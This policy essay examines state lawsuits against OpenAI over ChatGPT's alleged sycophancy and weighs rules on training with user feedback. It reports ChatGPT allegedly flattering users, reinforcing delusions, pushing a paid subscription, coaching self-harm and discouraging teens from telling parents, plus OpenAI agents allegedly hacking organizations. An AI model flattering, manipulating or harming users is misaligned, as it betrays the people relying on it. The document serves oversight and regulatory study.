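Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. It was the first state to sue over ChatGPT's allegedly dangerous design, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026).

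The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT agreeable and reluctant to say no, because flattery keeps people talking. It says longer conversations give OpenAI more training data, help it sell more expensive subscriptions and increase the company's value. One example is Allan Brooks, who, with ChatGPT's encouragement, came to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough. The complaint says that ChatGPT told him he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory, and that he bought one. A former OpenAI safety researcher later found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

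These allegations are about optimization, but the complaint's account of the facts never mentions the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is surprising, since OpenAI had publicly said that the reward may have contributed to the sycophancy of its April 2025 update. Florida quotes only OpenAI's earlier admission that the update "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous".

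Florida instead calls sycophancy a feature that OpenAI rolled out in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's research, which had found sycophancy in five chatbots by 2023. The April update also can't explain all the cases in the complaint. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT no later than April 15, more than a week before the update. An earlier version of GPT-4o may well have been too agreeable, but Florida would need evidence about how OpenAI trained that version.

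Some of the complaint's statistics are also weaker evidence than they seem. The complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". An honest chatbot would do the same if its users were right ten times as often as they were wrong. Measuring how often ChatGPT said "yes" to users who were wrong would be more informative.

### Whether rewarding approval is an unfair practice

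Florida's highest court has described an unfair practice as one that conflicts with settled public policy and is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially harmful to consumers. The complaint also argues that ChatGPT causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs its benefits.

The theory of credence goods supports Florida on the last point, because a user who can't tell that medical advice is wrong can't avoid being harmed by it. But weighing harms against benefits may favour OpenAI. In the invented example of 100 conversations, rewarding approval did more good than harm overall, so a court that looked only at totals would find for OpenAI, even though ten people were worse off. Florida could reply that a practice can be unethical or oppressive even if its total benefits exceed its harms.

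*OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a newsletter post by a lawyer writing as theinnovationattorney, describes a case built directly on the thumbs-up reward. On this theory, a company may have acted unfairly if it designed a product to maximize approval at the expense of accuracy, released it knowing about the conflict and failed to test it adequately. Anyone who received a sycophantic answer on an important matter would be a victim, whatever their age.

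OpenAI has conceded that it had no release test for sycophancy, which helps prove the part of the case about testing. What OpenAI knew would be more contested, because the company and its employees gave different accounts of how clear the warnings were. Messages from the Slack channel that staff reportedly set up to discuss sycophancy would matter more to this case than most of the examples in Florida's complaint.

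States can also use deception law to reach training, by challenging what companies say about it. OpenAI has said it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. If internal documents showed that it did, a state could call the statement deceptive even without a law against the practice itself. This gives legal weight to voluntary promises, but it gives companies a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones. Florida's deception claims concern ChatGPT's safety and reliability.

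The main requests listed in EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* would not directly stop OpenAI from training on users' approval. Florida asks the court to make OpenAI comply with the state's consumer law, to declare ChatGPT's marketing and sale a public nuisance, and to stop OpenAI from presenting ChatGPT as safe. It also wants to bar OpenAI from collecting or processing minors' data without notice and parental consent. That restriction could remove many teenagers' ratings from training but would leave adults' ratings in place.

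OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT is responsible for a shooting at Florida State University cited in the complaint, saying the chatbot only provided factual information. If a court accepted that defence, Florida could still pursue its claims about flattery, which involve encouragement and false assurances.

### Eight more states

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All eight rely on consumer protection law and also accuse the company of creating a public nuisance, according to *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five of the eight had signed the December letter.

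The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, which wins users' trust. They say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and coached some users to hurt themselves or others. Arizona says ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. Arkansas and Montana accuse OpenAI of unlawfully collecting data from minors. No court has yet ruled on whether any of these allegations are true.

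OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has protections for young people that many competitors lack. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's figures that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT is for people 13 and over, that those under 18 need a parent's permission, and that it reminds people to take breaks during long sessions.

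The average is mildly reassuring about the typical teenager, but readers can infer little from it about the heaviest users. If 95% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 5% spent 100 minutes, the average would be 14.5 minutes. The lawsuits are mostly about people like those 5%. OpenAI's figures on what teenagers use ChatGPT for have the same limitation, since a student may use it for homework all year and turn to it once in a crisis.

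The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). Such an order could in principle include a rule on the training objective, such as a limit on the weight of thumbs-up ratings. A judge or the settling parties would have to write the rule, and they could tailor it to OpenAI's training methods more easily than a legislature could.

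Flattery is only one of many subjects in these cases. The suits also cite incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked other organizations, and the states want to stop the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it meets certain conditions. A further suit, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, concerns the security of OpenAI's model testing. A settlement could address children's accounts and hacking without addressing training on user approval.

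A court order or settlement would also bind only OpenAI. When Meta settled with the states over teenagers' use of social media, its new safety measures didn't apply to other companies, and Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said of the October suits that the company wanted to work with states on policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

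## Options for restricting a feedback signal, and the objections

An industry-wide rule on training with user feedback could take at least six forms. They differ in how much they let the developer decide and how much an inspector would need to see.

| Option | What the developer would have to do | How to check | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Keep the signal out of training | Inspect training code and data records | The developer trains on a similar signal |
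| Monitoring only | Use the signal to find faults, but not to train or choose models | Inspect release records as well | Ratings still influence release decisions informally |
| Weight cap | Keep the signal below a set share of the total reward | Inspect the reward formula | The developer changes the scale of the scores |
| Counterweight | Pass an accuracy or sycophancy test before release | Rerun the test | The developer trains for the test |
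| Disclosure | Publish the signals and their weights | Compare the statement with internal records | The statement is vague or out of date |
| Separation | Keep people with revenue targets out of safety decisions | Inspect pay plans and release approvals | Executives apply pressure informally |

### Bans and monitoring-only rules

A legislature could write a one-sentence ban that names a signal, such as thumbs-up clicks or predicted return visits, but checking compliance would be harder. The cheerful tone that Meta got by rewarding heart reactions could also come from hiring graders who like cheerful answers, so an inspector would need the training code and a record of where each dataset came from.

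Developers could also switch to a signal that the ban doesn't name. Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted whether new users would stay. A ban on training for return visits would still allow training on hearts. If legislators banned hearts as well, developers could use thumbs-up clicks, which predicted retention nearly as well. Legislators could instead ban every signal that predicts retention, but correct answers presumably predict it too, so the ban would also cover training on correctness.

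Retention is one possible substitute. Han and colleagues would like to explore it, but they warn that very long-term signals are difficult to model because they have little to do with any single response. A ban on clicks and reactions would therefore remove the signals that are easiest to train on today. Regulators can also test the finished model, an approach that works whichever signal the developer used.

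A monitoring-only rule would let developers keep collecting ratings and reading complaints. But a developer that released the best-liked of many versions would still be optimizing for approval. A compromise would let poor ratings stop a release without letting good ratings count in its favour. Under that rule, winning its A/B test would not have counted in favour of releasing HH, the fawning version of GPT-4o.

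Even that compromise could keep models flattering. Many users disliked losing GPT-4o when OpenAI launched GPT-5, so a developer that blocked any model with lower approval ratings might never release a less flattering one. A drop in ratings should probably stop a release only when reviewers trace it to a real fault.

A narrower ban would cover only subjects that users can't judge, such as medicine and law, and would still let developers optimize for ratings of jokes and recipes. This follows the theory of credence goods closely, but what a model learns in one subject can affect its answers in another. Researchers have found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate, so a developer that rewarded charm in casual chat might still end up with a model that gives worse medical advice.

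### Capping the weight

Meta's three chatbots show how a cap might work. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, so a weight of *w* on predicted hearts gave them this share of the total:

share = *w* / (0.7 + 0.3 + *w*)

A weight of 0.1 comes to 9%, and 0.3 comes to 23%. A 10% cap would have allowed the 0.1 version and forbidden the 0.3 version, which lost more helpfulness and repeatedly output goodbyes.

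These shares mean little when the rewards use different scales. Han and colleagues report average helpfulness scores between 1.28 and 1.53, while predicted hearts, which are probabilities, averaged between 0.022 and 0.029.

Suppose a developer simply adds up the weighted scores and picks the answer with the highest total. A score then matters only to the extent that it varies among the candidate answers. If *s* is the typical variation in a score, a better measure of a signal's influence is

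effective share = *ws* / (sum of *ws* for all the rewards)

Suppose helpfulness and safety scores each vary by 0.5 and predicted hearts vary by 0.02. With weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, the effective share of hearts is 0.006/0.506, or about 1%. If the developer writes the same predictions as percentages, they vary by 2 instead of 0.02, and the effective share is 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. The official share is 23% in both cases.

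This makes a simple cap easy to evade. A developer could multiply the heart scores by 100 and divide their weight by 100. Training would not change, but the official share would fall from 23% to 0.3%.

Meta's arrangement was more complicated because each reward had its own set of prompts. On prompts from the hearts set, the chatbot wrote four answers and the one with the most predicted hearts was chosen, whatever the scale of the scores, so rescaling them would probably achieve little. But if the weight determines how much each prompt counts, a developer could offset a halved weight by using twice as many prompts.

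A cap on the effective share would close the rescaling loophole and leave several others:

- The developer could train for longer or relax the penalty for drifting from the original model, which would give every reward more effect.
- It could give hearts, thumbs-up clicks and predicted return visits a weight of 0.1 each. On their own they would each have less than 8% of the total, but together they would have 23%.
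- It could use thumbs-up clicks to train its helpfulness model, and approval would then influence a reward that has no cap.

Han and colleagues limited over-optimization by trying several weights and comparing the results. A regulator could require a similar comparison, in which the developer trains one version with the signal and one without it. The rule would limit how much less accurate or safe the version with the signal could be. How the developer wrote its formula would then matter much less.

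The extra training run may cost less than expected. Meta used 256 Nvidia H100 chips for one to two days per version, which would cost roughly $18,000 to $37,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for each chip. Larger models and longer training would cost much more, so a rule might require the comparison only for major releases.

### Tests before release

OpenAI's April 2025 update showed why a release test has to measure something that approval misses.

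A test needs enough prompts to detect a small rise in unsafe answers. In Meta's experiment, unsafe answers rose from 11.4% to 12.8% when hearts had a weight of 0.1. A developer would need to try about 8,500 prompts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small. If a company ran only 200 prompts and reported no significant difference, that would be very weak evidence that the two versions were equally safe.

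A developer could also pass by luck. Suppose a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer builds 20 equally flawed models and tests them all, the chance that at least one passes is 88%, assuming the results are independent. A rule could make this less likely by requiring the developer to report every attempt and retest the chosen model on new prompts.

The comparison also needs a fixed baseline. If a rule allowed each release to be one percentage point more sycophantic than the one before, ten releases could add ten points without breaking the rule. Utah's law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, instead requires testing to ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. That standard doesn't loosen if the previous model was bad, but measuring a therapist's risk is a large project.

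A chatbot that contradicted everybody would score very well on a test that counted only agreement with false beliefs, so regulators should make sure the test also includes users who are right. It should also include users who seem vulnerable, because standard tests missed the harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues' chatbot showed with only a few of its simulated users.

### Disclosing signals and weights

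A disclosure requirement would leave developers free to train as they like. A useful disclosure would list each feedback signal with its weight and scale, the penalty applied during training for model drift, and any user metrics used in release decisions. If the rule is vague, a company could comply by saying only that it uses feedback to improve its models.

Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) suggests more pointed questions, such as how a company separates measures of accuracy from measures of satisfaction during training. It also suggests asking whether the company has run A/B tests comparing more and less sycophantic behaviour, and what happened to retention and paid subscriptions. The answers could show whether managers knew that sycophancy increased revenue.

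Few users would read any of this, but researchers would, and so would attorneys general, who could challenge a false statement as deceptive.

Companies can make disclosures hard to compare by changing what they measure. When OpenAI released figures on users in distress, it warned that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones" (Georgetown Law, 2025). Companies sometimes have good reasons to improve a measure, so a rule could let them do so if they reported the old measure alongside the new one for a year or two.

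Publishing the weight given to every feedback signal carries some risk. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial, and people who knew exactly how a chatbot used hearts could send them in bulk to promote answers they liked. Companies could file the details confidentially with a regulator and publish a summary, but outside researchers would then have less information.

### Separating revenue from safety

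Georgetown Law also proposes that companies "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety". It doesn't elaborate, but other items on the list suggest what this might involve. Companies would record who authorized each release, link staff evaluations to safety as well as growth, and stop rewarding executives for sycophantic designs that raise retention. An inspector could ask how often safety reviews had overridden commercial priorities in the past year.

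According to HIT Consultant, internal company goals at Cerebral, a US telehealth company, allegedly pressured clinicians in 2021 and 2022 to prescribe stimulants such as Adderall even when patients didn't need them. If a company's targets can influence licensed professionals, they can also influence the engineers who choose a chatbot's reward.

But separation might not have stopped the April update to GPT-4o. Users liked it and came back more often, and staff could sincerely have seen both as signs of quality. A rule that covered only revenue targets would still let managers rely on satisfaction and return visits, and extending it to those measures would exclude nearly everyone who works on the product.

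Somebody also has to make the final decision, and a chief executive is responsible for both revenue and safety. A more practical version would let the safety team block a release and require any executive who overruled the team to sign an explanation, so that investigators would later know who had done so and why.

According to Georgetown's list, companies are unlikely to adopt its measures voluntarily, because doing so may conflict with how they make money.

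### What standards bodies could supply

Published standards deal mostly with how organizations manage AI risks in general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, issued a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. The profile lists over-reliance on AI systems and emotional entanglement with them as risks, which is close to the concern about flattery, but it leaves developers to decide what to reward.

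ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for the policies, risk assessments and records that an organization uses to manage AI. Auditors can certify companies against it, and a 2025 companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditing firms. A developer whose training heavily rewarded return visits could probably earn a certificate if it had assessed the risk and documented its decision.

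The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards to support the AI Act since the European Commission requested them in 2023. Those standards cover high-risk systems, which exclude most general chatbots. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models are expected to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but the code doesn't cap any reward signal.

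A standard for this problem would need to be much more technical. It could define the effective share of a reward, so that an inspector could compare two companies' figures. It could set one definition of sycophancy, specify the number of prompts and the length of the test conversations, and require some prompts to be kept secret so that developers couldn't train on them. It could also list the records a developer must keep for an auditor.

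Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* recommends that governments fund benchmarks that draw on clinical expertise, name trusted independent evaluators, and require developers to give external auditors access to their models. It also recommends separate designations for therapeutic products and general chatbots. Separate designations would help, but the paper cites a finding that 24% of American adults in a representative sample had used language models for mental health, so the tests would have to cover general chatbots too.

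Standards take years to develop. Federal agencies began developing the HCAHPS survey in 2002 and hospitals first used it in 2006, even though it covered only one kind of institution. Chatbot developers may change their training methods several times in four years. Large companies can also spare more staff for drafting committees than consumer groups can, so a standard may end up close to what those companies already do.

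### Losing useful complaints

The best argument against a strict ban is that feedback reveals real faults. When many people press thumbs-down on answers about a new tax form, the model has probably got the form wrong, and a developer that couldn't use those ratings would take longer to find out. ISO 9001, the best-known standard for quality management, requires companies to monitor how customers perceive them.

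Developers can use complaints without rewarding approval. Suppose 1,000 answers get a thumbs-down, 700 because they are wrong and 300 because they are true but unwelcome. Training directly on the clicks will discourage the true answers along with the errors. If expert reviewers check the answers first, the developer can correct the 700 and leave the 300 alone. One reviewer checking 100 answers a day would need 10 working days to get through them all.

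That is practical for 1,000 complaints but not for ten million, so a developer would have to review a sample and look for patterns. Sampling would miss some faults, which is a drawback of the rule.

### Users' choices and the case for narrower measures

Many people like warm, affirming chatbots, and a regulator who forbids companies to act on that preference overrides their choice. Ambrose (2026) defends this position in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank. One of the paper's headings is "Don't Scapegoat Sycophancy".

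Ambrose argues that "sycophancy" is too broad a term to regulate, because one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite and another may find them sycophantic. Some chatbots already let users pick a candid personality. Ambrose also cites Anthropic research in which only 9% of its chatbot's answers were sycophantic. He notes that users in the *Science* experiments preferred sycophantic models even when the advice was bad.

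Ambrose recommends narrower alternatives. Parents would get better controls, possibly including a setting that restricts sycophantic language, and could mark a child's device once to signal to apps and websites that the user is underage. Chatbots would follow a set procedure when a child mentions suicide and would label paid content. Ambrose also favours more research and shared industry standards.

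Several of these objections are reasonable whether or not thumbs-up clicks are a good training signal. The appeal to users' preferences is less convincing. If people prefer flattering answers even when the advice is bad, their ratings are a poor guide to good advice, which is a reason to be careful about training on them.

Choosing a friendly chatbot is also different from getting one because other people rated friendly answers highly. A developer barred from training on pooled ratings could still offer a friendly setting to anyone who wanted it.

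Ambrose was writing in August 2026, when New York's restriction on flattery was still a proposed bill. The objection about vague definitions is a good one against both that bill and the version signed in October, which takes effect in January 2027. It has much less force against a rule on training, because an inspector can find out whether thumbs-up clicks went into a reward model without deciding whether "please" is sycophantic.

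Parental controls also don't protect adults, and the 9% figure is only partly reassuring. At that rate, a chatbot would give 90,000 sycophantic answers in every million, and the average doesn't show whether those were about low-stakes subjects like poems or serious ones like chest pains.

Ambrose also warns that vague duties to prevent harm lead companies to overcorrect, for example by making it harder for people to get help with mental health or eating disorders. This is a serious risk with a sycophancy test with large penalties. A developer worried about failing might train its chatbot to refuse all personal questions, which would leave some people with nobody to ask.

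### Free speech

Ambrose expects content restrictions and bans on minors' use to raise First Amendment problems, and time limits to draw lawsuits. Some of the six options are more open to such challenges than others. A company could challenge a mandatory sycophancy test as a restriction on speech because the test applies to what a chatbot writes.

A ban on a training signal is easier to defend, because it applies regardless of subject and takes effect before the chatbot writes anything. The preliminary ruling on California's feed law gives this argument some support, though a chatbot developer would reply that training is how it decides what its chatbot will write.

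Disclosure rules can also face First Amendment objections, because the amendment limits what a government can force companies to say. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. A reward weight is a plain fact about a product, so a duty to disclose it should be easier to defend than a duty to report how a company defines hate speech.

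A government can avoid much of this by attaching conditions to something it buys or permits. A school district could refuse to buy a chatbot whose developer trains on pupils' ratings, and a state could impose a similar condition when it exempts a company from its licensing laws.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

Nobody has shown how much harm training on user approval has caused in real use. Georgetown Law acknowledges significant gaps in what is known about the causes and effects of sycophancy, and blames them partly on leading developers' limited transparency. If regulators wait for proof of harm while developers hold the relevant data, developers have a reason to publish less.

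A ban needs more evidence than a disclosure rule. If the concern turns out to be exaggerated, a disclosure rule will have created some paperwork and produced useful data. A ban will have deprived users of any improvements their ratings would have brought, and prevented anyone from measuring those improvements in products on the market. It therefore makes sense to require disclosure and testing before considering a ban.

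Medicare removed the pain questions before researchers could establish whether the questions had affected prescribing. A legislature that banned a signal could avoid this mistake by allowing supervised experiments and setting an expiry date, so that it would have to review the results before renewing the ban.

### An AI that prescribes acne treatments

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, upload photos of their face and check in weekly. The AI can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin, and human clinicians handle everything else.

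Nothing in the company's announcement or KSL's report suggests that Nolla trains its AI on patients' ratings, so what follows is hypothetical. An AI prescriber is still a good test of the options because patients can judge only some of its decisions. They can see whether their skin has cleared, but they can't easily tell whether a milder product would have worked or whether they needed a prescription at all.

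The timing of the feedback would matter a great deal. Some effective acne creams irritate the skin for several weeks before improving it. Suppose patients rate such a cream 3 out of 5 after one week and 4.5 after twelve, and rate a gentler but less effective gel 4 and then 3.5. An AI trained on the week-one ratings would learn to prescribe the gel, and one trained on the week-twelve ratings would learn to prescribe the cream.

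A complete ban on training with ratings would prevent both results. Nolla could instead train on before-and-after photographs, scored by dermatologists who didn't know which treatment each patient had used. A cap on the weight of early ratings would reduce the error but not eliminate it.

The pilot already uses doctors' reviews as a counterweight. Lund (2026) reports in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* that two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, a doctor reviews each case afterwards. From then on, doctors check 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move from one stage to the next, the company must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state.

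These are much stronger safeguards than any general chatbot faces, but the agreement target could miss overprescribing. Suppose 20 of the first 100 patients need no prescription, and the AI prescribes to five of them. If it gets everyone else right, it agrees with the doctors 95% of the time and meets the target, even though it overprescribed to a quarter of the patients who needed no prescription. If the state worries about overprescribing, it should ask for a separate agreement rate for patients who need no prescription.

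The safety target has a similar limit. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With 500 patients, it could be as high as about 0.6%. Topical acne treatments are fairly safe, so this uncertainty may be acceptable here, but it would not be for opioids.

The stages also depend on the number of patients treated. If Nolla reached the third stage and then retrained its AI on patients' ratings, doctors would check only a tenth of the new model's routine prescriptions, unless the state treated it as a new product. Requiring every substantially retrained model to return to full review would prevent this.

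Utah could add such conditions without a new law. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) exempts Nolla from some regulations on condition that it follows an approved proposal, which the parties can amend if they all sign. The agreement forbids Nolla to sell or transfer patients' data to third parties, with exceptions such as pharmacies and auditors, but that clause doesn't stop it from training its own AI on the same data.

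Staff with subscription targets should also have no say over when the AI prescribes. Nolla earns money for as long as patients keep subscribing, and a patient who gets no prescription has little reason to stay.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI renews existing prescriptions other than those for controlled substances, planned to collect satisfaction scores. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes patients' Net Promoter Score among the benchmarks from the third phase. This score is the percentage of customers who would enthusiastically recommend a service minus the percentage who are unhappy with it. Doctronic shares its benchmark results with the state medical board.

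This is monitoring, and the same list of benchmarks includes agreement with doctors and how often pharmacists ask for a human review. But the score could still mislead the board. Suppose 60% of patients whose renewals go through are enthusiastic and 10% are unhappy, which gives a score of 50. If the AI properly refuses one patient in ten, and all of those patients are unhappy, the overall score drops to 35, so a careless AI that approved everyone would look better. Reporting separate scores for approved and refused patients would remove that distortion.

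Another Doctronic benchmark is the share of eligible requests that the AI approves without changes. If the company or the state treated a higher share as a success, the AI would be rewarded for approving requests even if nobody asked patients for feedback. The proposal also describes using clinical outcomes in training, which is better than using ratings, provided that the records include patients who became ill because the AI approved requests it should have refused.
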